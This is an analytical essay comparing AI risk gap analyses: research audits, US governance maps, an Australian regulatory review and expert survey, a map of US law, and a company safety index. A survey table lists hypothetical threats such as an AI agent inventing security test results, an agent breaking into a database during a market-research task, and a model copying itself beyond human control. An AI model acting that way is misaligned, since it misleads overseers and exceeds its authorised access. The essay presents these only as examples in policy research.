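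Other differences do come from the data. Strauss and colleagues included academic papers, which IAPS did not, so they could report that research on ethics and bias now came almost entirely from universities. They could also compare the influence of corporate and academic research. The corporate papers had about 120,000 citations, against 79,000 for the academic ones, even though there were fewer than half as many corporate papers.

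Where the two lists overlap, both groups found that research concentrates heavily on a few technical topics and that little of it covers agents (AI systems that act with some independence). Strauss and colleagues wrote that their findings broadly confirmed the earlier ones. The concentration on a few technical topics is fairly well established for published research up to early 2025. Neither group coded the same papers with both lists, which would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the categories.

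The two groups also explained the gaps differently. IAPS looked for areas that companies had little commercial reason to study. Strauss and colleagues blamed both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, by which they meant a concern with unlikely but catastrophic outcomes that draws attention from present harms. IAPS chose its scope out of that same concern with large-scale harm. The groups disagreed about which harms deserve priority, and because each built its view into its definition of safety research, recounting the papers can't settle the disagreement.

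The proposed remedies follow from the same views. The AI Disclosures Project wants companies to share logs and other records of how their products behave. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors deeper access and regulators the strongest powers. Researchers and companies would get some protection from lawsuits. These recommendations fit the project's purpose of promoting disclosure, but the argument for them doesn't depend on the 4 percent figure, because outsiders would need such records to study deployed AI even if companies had published ten times as many papers.

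Both audits rely mainly on published work, so neither can establish that companies ignore a risk. A company may study how its chatbot persuades people and not publish the results. IAPS thought companies were especially likely to withhold robustness research, since publishing it might help attackers. Strauss and colleagues see the secrecy as part of the problem, because the public can't learn from unpublished research.

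### A map of government documents

Researchers have used the same approach on laws and policies. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) coded more than 950 governance documents against several lists, including 24 categories of AI risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative worked on the project with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which supplied the documents from its AGORA archive. An update in April 2026 brought the total to more than 1,000 documents (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

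The MIT initiative works closely with researchers at the University of Queensland, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*. The map's overview page includes thanks to a law firm and to people at organisations including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, both of which work on AI risk, but it doesn't name a funder. Hung and colleagues, who used the map for their September 2026 study of 684 US federal documents, thank the Cambridge AI Safety Hub for coordinating and supporting the work and name no grant. Their most prominent finding concerns finance and health care, although a sceptic might have expected a project with that support to put loss of control first.

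The team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the coder. According to a bilingual newsletter's summary of the April update, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team also replaced a five-point scale with the three-point one that Hung and colleagues used. The team intended the change to make the scores more reliable and the model less overconfident.

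"Governance failure" was a particularly hard category to code because it means the risk that rules and oversight don't keep up with AI, and nearly every governance document discusses rules and oversight. On an older page, *AI Governance Map*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that the language model handled the category too poorly for the result to be usable. CSET's summary of the pilot nonetheless listed governance failure first among the most covered risks, without the warning. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now ranks it second and cautions more generally that the model tends to overstate coverage wherever governance language appears.

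Under the federal study's coding instructions, a document that describes oversight structures counts as covering governance failure only if it explains how those structures might fail. Even so, 267 of the 684 documents received credit for the category, and 107 of those reached good coverage, more than for any other risk.

This bias makes coverage look better than it is, so an analyst who wanted to exaggerate gaps would be unlikely to choose it. But it can still distort comparisons between risks. If the model overstates coverage of governance failure and codes job losses correctly, job losses will look more neglected by comparison than they are. The bias can't explain the low counts in the least-covered categories, such as risks from interacting AI systems, which appear in only nine documents.

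### What the 684 documents include

Most of the archive consists of English-language US government documents, many of them only proposals. CSET separately analysed 147 AI-related laws from the archive that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Because the federal study also counts bills, it describes its measure as "documentary attention".

Each document counts once, whatever its importance. One enacted item is part of a flood-forecasting law and mentions AI as a possible research topic for a National Weather Service fellowship. Another is a section of an act against human trafficking. Each counts as much as a major executive order, and Hung and colleagues list this equal weighting among their study's limitations. Narrow documents like these also lower the percentage of the collection that deals with any particular risk, much as budget items lowered the regulated share in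 one of the recounts of state laws.

The archive includes few general laws except those that legislators adapted for AI, so it lacks much of the regulation of finance and health care, the sectors with the widest mismatch.

Even within the same set of documents, the coding rule affects which risks seem neglected. Hung and colleagues measure breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those mentions that reach good coverage.

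| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe AI | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 43% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Risks from interacting AI systems | 9 | 1 | 11% |

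Toxic content, AI that pursues its own goals and environmental harm each appear in 38 documents, so a children's charity, an AI safety group and an environmental group could each report that only 6 percent of federal AI documents mention its main concern. But toxic content is covered in more depth than any other risk in the study, while only two documents set out detailed measures on environmental harm. To show a gap, the children's charity would do better to cite breadth, and the environmental group could cite either breadth or depth.

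### How the federal study calculates a mismatch

To decide which sectors most need attention, Hung and colleagues compared the documents with expert ratings from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The 272 experts took part in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants respond anonymously and can revise their views between rounds. This limits the influence of the most senior people.

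The basic score, called attention divergence, applies to one risk in one sector:

**attention divergence = normalized vulnerability − sector share**

If experts rate a sector's vulnerability at 3.5 out of 5, the normalized figure is (3.5 − 1)/4 = 0.625. If 30 percent of the documents on that risk mention the sector, the divergence is 0.625 − 0.30 = 0.325.

The authors use the score only to rank sectors, because a rating of 0.625 doesn't mean that 62.5 percent of documents should mention the sector.

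Their warning that most scores are positive "by construction" follows from the arithmetic. Experts generally rated sectors above 2.5, which becomes a normalized vulnerability above 0.375. Most documents cover only a few sectors, so the share that mention any one sector is often low. A middling rating of 3 becomes 0.5, so half of all the documents on a risk would have to mention that sector for the divergence to reach zero. Under this formula, nearly every sector would appear to have a gap, even in a country with excellent AI law.

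Finance comes first partly because experts gave it the maximum median score of 5 on 17 of the 24 risks. Only 93 of the 684 documents mention it.

A broad law can widen the measured gap for a sector even when it gives companies in that sector more duties. Of the 160 documents that mention fraud, about 32, or 20 percent, also mention finance. If Congress passed ten new laws against AI fraud that bound every company, including banks, but named no sector, the share would fall to 32 of 170, or 19 percent, and the divergence for finance would rise from 0.80 to 0.81.

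To get one score for a sector, Hung and colleagues square its 24 divergences, average the squares and take the square root. This gives extra weight to large mismatches. For two risks, divergences of 0.4 and 0.4 give a score of 0.4, while divergences of 0.1 and 0.7 give 0.5, even though the plain average is the same. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector that appears in more documents than its rating would suggest gets a higher score too, although most of the individual divergences are shortfalls.

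Another version of the score accounts for depth by replacing the sector share with a coverage value, the square root of the product of share and adjusted depth. Adjusted depth runs from 0.1, when no document reaches good coverage, to 1, when all of them do. In the example above, with a share of 0.30, the divergence would rise from 0.325 to about 0.45 if none of the documents gave good coverage and fall to about 0.08 if all of them did. Detail can therefore matter more than the number of mentions. Finance and health care had the largest mismatches in this version, and the scores for national security and the information sector were also worse than on mentions alone.

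The MIT initiative supplied the list of risks, the document scores and the expert survey. Hung and colleagues needed a common list to compare the documents with the expert ratings, but sharing one means that the ratings aren't an outside check on the coding. If the list splits one concern into several categories, those categories get more weight in both the document scores and the ratings when one is subtracted from the other.

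### From a mismatch to a claim about regulation

Hung and colleagues warn several times that a high score doesn't prove weak regulation, and add that a long, detailed document may have little effect in practice. The study is still useful for choosing sectors to examine more closely. For example, it gives readers a reason to check whether banks face adequate rules on AI fraud, but they would still have to read banking law to find out.

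Their discussion section is less careful in places. It describes some sectors as "not receiving the regulatory attention commensurate with their rated vulnerability" and suggests that states may have to step in. These are statements about regulation, but the data come from a collection of AI-specific documents, many of which never became law. A campaigner could quote the sentence about sectors accurately and leave out the limitations that appear a few pages later.

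Publicity for the MIT map has made broader claims. MIT FutureTech's *MIT AI Risk Repository Releases Impactful Findings* (2025) announced "comprehensive findings" on how different sectors and jurisdictions address AI risks and mentioned no limitations. The map's website warns that its collection doesn't represent AI governance worldwide. The older version of the site also inferred that legislators were willing to give attention to model safety rather than to "human centered risks", oddly giving AI welfare as an example. The current version suggests more cautiously that some topics may simply be more mature or fit existing legal concepts better.

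Companies that sell AI products also have an interest in such maps. *The AI Risk Repository as Your Governance Superpower*, by the software vendor Airia, describes an executive who shows a board where regulators are "actually intervening" and where the gaps are. The board then approves a budget that puts 60 percent of the money into three areas of risk. A map based largely on proposed documents can't show where regulators intervene, because they can't enforce a bill that failed. It also omits most of the general laws that the company could break. FM magazine misread the MIT research on risk frameworks in a similar way.

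These readers had different reasons to overstate what the documents showed. The university wanted attention for its research, the vendor was promoting a tool, and the magazine wanted a clear headline. In each case, the researchers had already published the relevant warnings, so better disclosure in the original study would not have prevented the error.

### An audit that rewards enforcement

An individual can publish a gap analysis without the backing of an institution. In April 2026, Covi Franklin posted *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. Franklin (2026) scored 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks. Each document got 0 for a risk it didn't mention, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average score was 0.64.

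The top score of 3 requires a means of enforcement, such as audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body, but in the federal study a document can reach the top level for clear and detailed measures even if nobody enforces them. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight broad categories, 12 percent of the scores reached at least 2, but only 2 percent reached 3. Someone who thinks voluntary standards work well could make 2 the top score and report about six times as much full coverage.

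Franklin's recommendations match the scoring rule. Franklin argues that more voluntary commitments would add little and that governments need powers to inspect and sanction AI companies, perhaps on the model of nuclear inspections. That may be right, but the low scores can't establish it, because the scale rates enforcement above a detailed promise by design.

The average is also a poor measure of protection. Suppose one law covered all 29 risks with full enforcement and the other 20 documents covered none. Everyone under that law would be protected against every risk on the list, yet the average would be 0.14, far below the 0.64 that Franklin reports as an enormous gap. Taking the best score for each risk within each jurisdiction would better reflect the protection people there can rely on. The invented example of ten documents has the same problem, since one good statute might be enough.

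Franklin's comparison between documents is more informative. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, while the EU's AI Act averaged 1.3. On economic risks, Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 and DeepMind's scored 0. Franklin argues that companies write detailed rules for technical dangers, which they need to manage to keep selling AI, and ignore problems they help to cause, such as the concentration of market power. The scores fit that explanation, but they could also simply reflect the policies' purpose, which is to manage severe dangers from a company's own models. Few people would expect such a policy to address unemployment.

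The summary contains an error that affects the main conclusion. Franklin writes that no company policy scored 3 on any risk, but an average of 2.3 requires at least one score above 2. Either some company policies received credit for enforcement or the averages are wrong. Franklin published the scores with the supporting excerpts and invited corrections, so readers can look for the mistake.

### Where the studies agree

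All four analyses found gaps in the coverage of risks from AI agents. IAPS found no company papers mainly about multi-agent safety, and the AI Disclosures Project found little on agents of any kind. Only 9 of the 684 federal documents mention risks from AI systems interacting with each other. Franklin's list had no clear place for autonomous agents, and the post reports that none of the 21 documents covered them coherently.

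This agreement is some evidence for the finding, because the four studies used different lists and coding rules, and two examined research papers while the others examined policies. The AI Disclosures Project also openly criticises the concern with catastrophic risk that motivated IAPS. However, IAPS's count of zero was partly due to a search error, and none of the data on company papers go past March 2025. The evidence is strongest for federal documents up to January 2026, where even a coder that tended to overcount coverage found almost none.

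Franklin and Hung and colleagues also agree that policies contain little about economic harm. In the federal study, 36 documents mention inequality or worse jobs, but only 7 cover the subject well. Economic risks had the lowest average of Franklin's eight categories. This agreement is less persuasive because both collections consist mainly of documents about AI. Laws on employment, competition and unemployment insurance would apply to workers or businesses that AI harms, but almost none of these laws mention AI.

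## Legal reviews and expert surveys of whether existing law is enough

A legal review can cover the general laws that a search of AI-specific documents misses. Lawyers or officials start from a possible harm and work out who would be responsible for it under current law. An expert survey is quicker because respondents only rate how well current law or policy deals with each risk.

In 2025, two Australian government agencies reviewed their own laws and found that some definitions might need amending. An Australian campaigning charity surveyed 64 experts the same year, and large majorities called current government measures inadequate. These findings differ but could both be right, because the agencies and the charity asked about different risks.

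### The proposal to pause Australia's guardrails

The Australian government at first leaned towards new rules. In January 2024, after a public consultation, it reported hearing that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", according to Research Professional News' *Australia will strengthen law for "high-risk" applications of artificial intelligence*. In September 2024 it proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, which would have required companies to manage risks, test their models and be open about their data.

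Three months later the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission, an independent economic advisory body, for reforms that would raise productivity through data and digital technology. In an interim report in August 2025, the commission advised the government to complete gap analyses of current law, to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until those analyses were complete, and to use AI-specific law only as a last resort.

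The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), gives three objections to the guardrails: they did not account for what existing regulation does, they might have classed common chatbots such as ChatGPT as inherently high-risk, and they regulated companies' procedures instead of the harms themselves. For example, AI in medical devices already has to meet similar requirements, so the commission thought repeating them would raise costs without improving outcomes.

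The Treasurer asked the commission about productivity, and this affected what it measured. The commission estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years but gave no comparable estimate of the cost of AI's harms. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, objected to this omission in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*. The commission has legal protection for its independence, consults publicly and discloses its commissioners' outside interests, but these safeguards don't broaden the question it was asked.

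The commission also argued that rich countries had reached no consensus on how to regulate AI. It wrote that "almost half" of the 38 OECD members had no AI-specific law in force, which is true if countries are weighted by economic output (49 percent). By the commission's own table, only 13 of the 38 countries had passed no such law, or 14 with the United States, which had state laws but no federal one. Another 23 countries (61 percent) had broad AI laws, although 22 belong to the European Union and share a single act. Weighting by economic output is defensible because companies care about market size, but a reader who took "almost half" as a count of countries would think AI laws were rarer than they are.

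### How the commission would look for gaps

The commission wants each agency to review the laws in its own field. The agency would start with a particular use of AI and ask whether it makes serious harm more likely than without AI. It would then identify who can influence the risk and whether an existing rule covers it, or could with clearer guidance or better enforcement. If not, the government should first try to amend the rule or write a technology-neutral law, which applies whatever tool a person uses. The government should consider an AI-specific law only if those options would fail.

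The remedy depends on the kind of gap. AI can make a rare harm common, as it did with sexual deepfakes. Parliament responded in 2024 by making it a crime to share sexual images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. In other cases, it is unclear whether a law applies to AI. Reviews of consumer law and medical device law both found that the definition of "manufacturer" might need amending. Fraud law clearly applies, but AI makes fraud easier, so the commission would look first at enforcement and penalties. AI can also make it hard for a victim to prove whether the developer, the business using the system or an individual user was at fault.

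The commission's chosen template was a review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The TGA found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, although it called for further review and consultation in many of its findings. Because the review focused on one piece of legislation, the TGA could link each finding to the text that might need changing. The health department and the Treasury had also completed reviews. The Reserve Bank and the banking regulator were monitoring AI but had not announced public reviews.

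This method works well for harms that already have a regulator. It is less suited to general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, a review of medical devices or consumer law would probably do little to establish whether the developer should have tested the model before release. Each agency could review its own field competently and still leave that question to someone else. The commission wants agencies to work with the government's new AI Safety Institute, which may notice some of these risks, but still asks them to assess harm one use at a time.

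### The AI Legislation Stress Test

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on the long-term future of humanity, studied the risks that this approach could miss. On 19 August 2025, two weeks after the commission's interim report, it published a survey, the AI Legislation Stress Test. In the press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), Australians for AI Safety, a campaign that Good Ancestors helps to organise, presented the survey as an answer to the government's call for a gap analysis.

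In *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on national cyber security policy, the charity Good Ancestors reported how 64 surveyed experts rated each of five threats.

| Threat | Example | Current measures inadequate | At least moderate harm likely within five years | High impact if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | An AI agent invents the results of a security test | 78% | 71% | 48% |
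| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent asked for market research breaks into a database | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | Someone removes the safeguards from a model that anyone can download | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model helps people build weapons or mount cyberattacks | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | A model copies itself or improves itself beyond human control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

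"Likely" meant a chance of at least 55 percent. "Moderate" harm began at about nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in economic cost. "High impact" began at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and "catastrophic" harm meant more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or A$20 billion.

The financial threshold for moderate harm is low. Australians lost more than A$2 billion to scams in 2024, according to Davis and colleagues, so AI would reach the threshold if it caused 1 percent of a year's scam losses. The seven in ten experts who expect "moderate or greater" harm from unreliable agents may have been thinking mainly of financial losses, though readers might picture deaths. Good Ancestors describes some of the thresholds as annual totals in one place and leaves out the period in another.

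The experts rated how severe each threat would be if it happened. Australians for AI Safety omitted that condition when it wrote in its press release that 42 percent of experts thought dangerous capabilities would kill over 1,000 Australians a year, or cost more than A$20 billion, without effective regulation. Only a third of the experts thought this threat was likely to cause even moderate harm.

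*AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist by the survey team, makes a similar mistake when it compares loss of control to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. It puts the likelihood of loss of control at 10 to 20 percent over five years, and the median expert rated the impact as catastrophic. But the 10 to 20 percent is the chance of at least moderate harm, so the chance of catastrophic harm can't be higher and is probably lower.

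### What the experts' answers can support

Experts rated the adequacy of government measures separately, so the low harm thresholds don't affect the main finding. The sample size isn't a serious problem either, because a result of 93 percent in a random sample of 64 people would have a margin of error of only about six points.

How the experts were recruited matters more. Australians for AI Safety describes them as coming from "top universities, law firms and AI labs", and Good Ancestors lists their fields as AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. Neither the press release nor the submission explains how Good Ancestors found them or how many came from each field. If it recruited mainly through its own campaigns, the percentages would largely reflect its supporters' views. Alexander Saeri, whose survey of 272 experts supplied the ratings for the US federal study, also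 contributed to the Stress Test.

The survey question was also broader than some of the headlines suggested. Good Ancestors asked whether "current Australian Government measures" were adequate, and its chart groups the answers as inadequate, moderately adequate or adequate. The press release reported that experts had found "current laws" inadequate, and InnovationAus called the survey a gap analysis of existing laws. Government measures include funding, staff and technical expertise as well as laws. Australia had no AI safety institute at the time, so an expert could have called the measures inadequate for that reason while thinking the law was adequate.

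Experts may also have had different benchmarks in mind for "inadequate". *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) uses air travel as its benchmark. In a survey, 94 percent of Australians expected AI to meet aviation safety standards, but according to expert assessments, current AI development was 4,000 times riskier. Noetel, a professor at the University of Queensland, compared this to five airliners crashing every day. AI has not killed people on that scale, so the comparison must rest on forecasts of future disasters.

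The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, later published an article crediting Good Ancestors with having "mapped the regulatory gaps across five threat vectors". The percentages can't be used to map those gaps because they don't show which law falls short.

The charity's submission identifies some legal gaps that lawyers can check. It argues that no Australian rule requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or forbids the release of a model that has them. It also argues that the law on critical infrastructure covers AI data centres only if they serve the government or other critical infrastructure. Finally, it points out that computer crime usually requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind. If an agent breaks into a database while its user wanted only lawful market research, the user may not have had the necessary intent, and the agent can't be prosecuted because it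 isn't a person. These claims are better evidence of a legal gap than the 93 percent figure, because a single counterexample in existing law could disprove them.

Good Ancestors also narrowed its own claim. In The Strategist, it accepted that existing regulators "have most AI risks under control", citing medical devices and aviation. A group trying to exaggerate every gap would be unlikely to write that. It argued that nobody was in charge of general-purpose models, which is close to the weakness in the commission's method.

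Someone could accept every rating in the survey and still prefer a broader infrastructure law, stronger security agencies or an international treaty to the reforms Good Ancestors proposed. The charity made ten recommendations, led by an AI safety institute and an Australian AI Act. The act would require leading developers to publish safety plans and reports on each model, let a regulator make international standards compulsory, and set stricter safeguards for open-weight models. Good Ancestors had already called for the institute and the act in its *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, which predates the survey. Australians for AI Safety had also graded parties on both reforms before the 2025 election, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

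### A quick review, or a research body

Davis and colleagues at the Human Technology Institute observed that "stakeholders and authoritative bodies differ on what such a gap analysis would entail". They thought it would be a mistake to search all of Australian law for deficiencies, because the task is too big and the government can make good policy without it. They proposed a quick review of the areas where AI poses the greatest risk.

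Davis and colleagues wanted the government to keep developing the guardrails in the meantime, as what they call framework legislation. This would set default definitions and rules for high-risk AI across the economy, and Parliament could depart from them in other laws where it had reason to. They also wanted reforms the government had already consulted on, such as stronger privacy law, to go ahead without another review.

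A quick review would be more likely to finish, but somebody would first have to decide which risks are greatest. Good Ancestors would probably choose weapons and loss of control, while a trade union might choose surveillance at work, so their reviews could find different gaps. Davis and colleagues asked for independent modelling of AI's harms, which would give the choice a better basis. They pointed out that failures of automated systems can be expensive, citing Robodebt, a scheme that used a crude algorithm to issue debt notices to welfare recipients. They acknowledged that it did not use AI. The government expected Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but it led to A$2.4 billion in payouts.

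The commission rejected designing the guardrails while the reviews were still under way, arguing that officials would not yet know how the new rules fitted with existing ones. That is a fair objection to detailed rules, but a weaker one to a framework that Parliament could override in any field where a better rule already existed.

The Gradient Institute, a non-profit research institute, responded to the interim report with a more basic objection in *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025). It argued that the commission had treated AI as an ordinary technology, since the commission's recommendations would still make sense if "AI" were replaced with a new form of transport.

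The institute argued that the most advanced general-purpose systems differ from ordinary technologies because their abilities change at an unpredictable pace, people find unanticipated uses for them, and even their developers understand little of how they work inside. A use-by-use review could therefore be out of date by the time it appears, and regulators may lack the knowledge to judge the risk. By recommending a pause, the commission had assumed that it was safe to wait.

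However, this objection doesn't support the guardrails. The Gradient Institute wrote that the most urgent step was "not necessarily to impose broad, mandatory regulations today", and called for a national body to research, monitor and measure AI. The institute does technical research on AI, so it has an interest in more public money for such research, just as Good Ancestors has an interest in the reforms it campaigns for. The case for the national body is still strong, because agencies need technical knowledge to carry out the commission's reviews as well as to write new rules.

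### What the government decided

After an economic roundtable in August 2025, Chalmers promised a gap analysis of existing laws. Industry groups already wanted the government to rely on current law, while some unions and academics wanted one overarching act. AAP's *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork* reports that the promise divided them further and that one expert called it dithering.

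On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan, which left out the mandatory guardrails. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of comments by Australian academics and other specialists, described the plan as a shift away from them. The government now relied on what it called Australia's "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks". Less than two years earlier, it had reported hearing that existing laws probably failed to prevent harm. Most of the legal framework had stayed the same since then, apart from a few changes such as the law on deepfakes, so what had mainly changed was the government's view of how much protection was enough.

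The commission delivered its final report eight days after the plan came out. The government had already abandoned the guardrails, and the commission dropped its separate recommendation to pause them. Instead, it listed them as an example of AI-specific law that should be a last resort.

The Australian Government (2026) responded to a Senate committee's report on AI in March 2026, confirming that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It was providing A$29.8 million over four years for the AI Safety Institute, which would test the most advanced models and advise ministers and regulators but "will not be a regulator". The government reported that the Department of Home Affairs, which leads on AI and national security, expected AI to amplify existing security risks and possibly create new ones. It described the department's work on such risks, including a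 group of agencies that deals with AI and synthetic biology. The response gave no timetable for completing the remaining legal reviews.

As of March 2026, business groups had therefore got the delay they wanted, and Good Ancestors had got one of its two main reforms, the safety institute. The survey may have helped, but Australia had already acknowledged the importance of such institutes when it signed an international declaration in Seoul in 2024. Good Ancestors later polled 139 professionals, who were excited by the institute but warned that bureaucracy could put off talented staff, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026).

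The government is still changing general laws. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions they largely automate, if those decisions affect people's rights or interests. The duty applies to automation in general, so it fits the commission's preference for technology-neutral law.

### The App Association's map of US law

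In the United States, ACT, an app developers' group funded largely by Apple, has taken the Australian government's starting point further with its map of existing laws. ACT invited comments on the map's seven-category outline until 16 January 2026 and promised a full report with case law and policy proposals.

| Category | Example of a law | What it could apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, discrimination and civil rights | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | A hiring tool that screens out more applicants of one race |
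| Consumer protection, deception and market harm | Federal Trade Commission Act | False claims about what an AI product can do |
| Privacy, data protection and biometrics | Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | A database of faces collected without consent |
| Safety, health and high-risk physical systems | Product liability law | A defective self-driving car |
| Intellectual property and digital replicas | State right of publicity laws | A copy of a singer's voice in an advertisement |
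| Labour rights | National Labor Relations Act | Monitoring that discourages workers from organising |
| Liability, accountability and AI-generated speech | Negligence and defamation law | False statements, bad professional advice, the conduct of autonomous agents |

This list has little in common with the one Good Ancestors used. Good Ancestors' two threats from AI agents fit ACT's last category, and product liability might apply to some of its other threats. But ACT's list omits people who use a model to build a weapon, misuse of open-weight models, and loss of control. Good Ancestors did not ask its experts about discrimination, privacy, copyright or workers' rights. Each got the result one would expect from its list, since ACT covered the areas where existing law is strongest and Good Ancestors covered those where it is probably weakest.

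An omission from the outline doesn't prove a gap in US law. For example, ACT doesn't list federal computer crime law, which can apply to someone who uses AI to break into a network. The full report may include some of the omitted laws.

ACT also treats an area as covered if a law could apply, even when the courts haven't decided whether it does. The outline calls it a "key question" whether developers owe a duty of care under negligence law to people injured further down the chain. Courts haven't resolved whether Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, also protects the makers of AI systems. Defamation rulings conflict, and it is unsettled whether training models on copyrighted work is legal. An analyst who required settled law would find gaps in the category that matters most for AI agents.

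Many of the listed laws also work mainly after someone has been harmed. A rejected job applicant can sue and may win compensation, which also gives other employers a reason to be careful. Compensation is less useful after a disaster that kills a thousand people or costs more than the company responsible could pay. Some of the laws apply in advance, such as the required federal review of certain medical AI before it goes on sale, but the outline lists no equivalent for a general-purpose model.

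### Who has to prove the gap

Gap analyses have influence in these debates partly because requiring one before regulating puts the burden of proof on people who want a new rule. The Productivity Commission sees them as a "prerequisite" for AI-specific regulation. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, a summary for clients of an Australian law firm, Dawson and Amir (2026) took a key theme of the final report to be that government should adopt only measures "proven necessary by way of a gap analysis". ACT also wants Congress to study existing law first.

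Those who benefit from the test tend to support it. The commission named ten participants who wanted to delay mandatory rules until the gap analyses were complete, including Amazon, National Australia Bank and the Tech Council of Australia. It named 14 who disagreed, including trade unions, children's charities and Good Ancestors. Another three, including the Law Council of Australia, supported gap analyses but had reservations about a delay. Most participants liked the idea of a gap analysis but disagreed about what should happen until it was complete.

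The test has a good purpose, which is to prevent duplicate law. If a company already tests its medical AI for the TGA, a second set of tests for another regulator helps neither the company nor its patients. Unnecessary rules can also do damage. The commission cites studies of the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, which found that investment in new technology companies fell 24 percent relative to the United States and that the number of new apps entering the market halved. Davis and colleagues replied that there is "little, if any, evidence" that such laws stifle innovation, which is hard to reconcile with those studies. Their stronger objection was that the commission had counted the law's drawbacks without counting the harms it prevented.

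Requiring proof of a legal gap before regulating can be a demanding test. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule would cost companies A$100 million a year. It would prevent A$500 million of harm a year if the gap is real, and none if existing law already deals with the problem. While officials investigate, the rule is worth having if the chance of a real gap is more than 20 percent (100/500). At a 40 percent chance, the expected benefit is A$200 million a year, twice the cost, but a government that insisted on proof would still wait.

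Governments find it hard to repeal laws, so a duplicate rule might go on costing money long after the review had shown it to be unnecessary, which would raise the 20 percent threshold. Irreversible harms, such as deaths, would lower it. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for expensive rules against modest, reversible harms, and weakest for cheap rules against catastrophes. A duty to test the most powerful models for help with biological weapons might well be in the second group, but the commission's test doesn't distinguish between the two.

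The commission asked agencies to finish "as soon as possible" and to start any missing reviews immediately, but it set no deadline, which makes delay a bigger problem. Reviewers also can't settle some questions by reading statutes. ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, from a research centre on automated decision-making, points out that Australia has almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. If reformers have to wait for the courts to reveal a gap, someone must first suffer the harm and be able to afford a lawsuit. Companies also hold much of the evidence about how their products behave, so reformers may be unable to prove a gap even when one exists.

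The government also didn't hold existing law to the same test, because it dropped the guardrails before the gap analyses could show whether that law was enough. A Lowy Institute article on the plan warned that flexibility without a defined destination is "indistinguishable from drift". A government can reasonably judge that it should keep existing law while the risks are uncertain, but an unfinished gap analysis isn't evidence for that judgement.

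An open-ended review may not even give businesses what they say they want. The commission argued that uncertainty about future rules discourages investment, citing companies that had said so. One of them, the accounting software firm MYOB, wanted to know whether the guardrails were still coming, when, and who would be legally responsible. Montu, a health company, feared excessive regulation but also thought that a lack of clear rules "creates risks of its own". Abandoning the guardrails settled whether they were coming soon, but left open who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. A fixed date for each review would help with that, and would limit how long people bear the risk if the gap is real.

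## Report cards on AI companies

A report card grades AI companies on their safety practices. It mostly covers voluntary policies, test results and public statements, so it can reveal gaps that a review of statutes would miss. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies last summer, and none got better than a C+. The institute chose six subjects to grade, and leaving out one in particular would raise the top grade to a B- without changing the order of the top four companies.

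### From 37 indicators to one grade

The institute's staff choose the companies, mainly those with the most capable models, and include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They also choose the six domains and the 37 indicators within them. An indicator is a topic on which staff collect facts, such as whether outside experts test a model before its release. The domains are risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10).

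Staff then gather evidence from company documents, research papers, news reports and outside tests. They also email each company a survey of about 35 questions on matters companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protection. For the Summer 2026 edition, they stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and wrote up their findings in grading sheets.

The institute selected seven outside reviewers, who volunteered their time, to read the sheets. Each reviewer grades only the domains they know well, giving a company one letter grade per domain and deciding how much each indicator matters. The sheets describe what each letter means, so reviewers are supposed to judge each company against a fixed standard rather than against its rivals.

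The institute converts the letters to numbers. An A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0 and a D is 1.0, and a plus adds about 0.3 while a minus subtracts about 0.3. If four reviewers gave a company a B, a C+, a C and a D for one domain, the average would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0 + 1.0)/4, or about 2.1, which is a C. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores.

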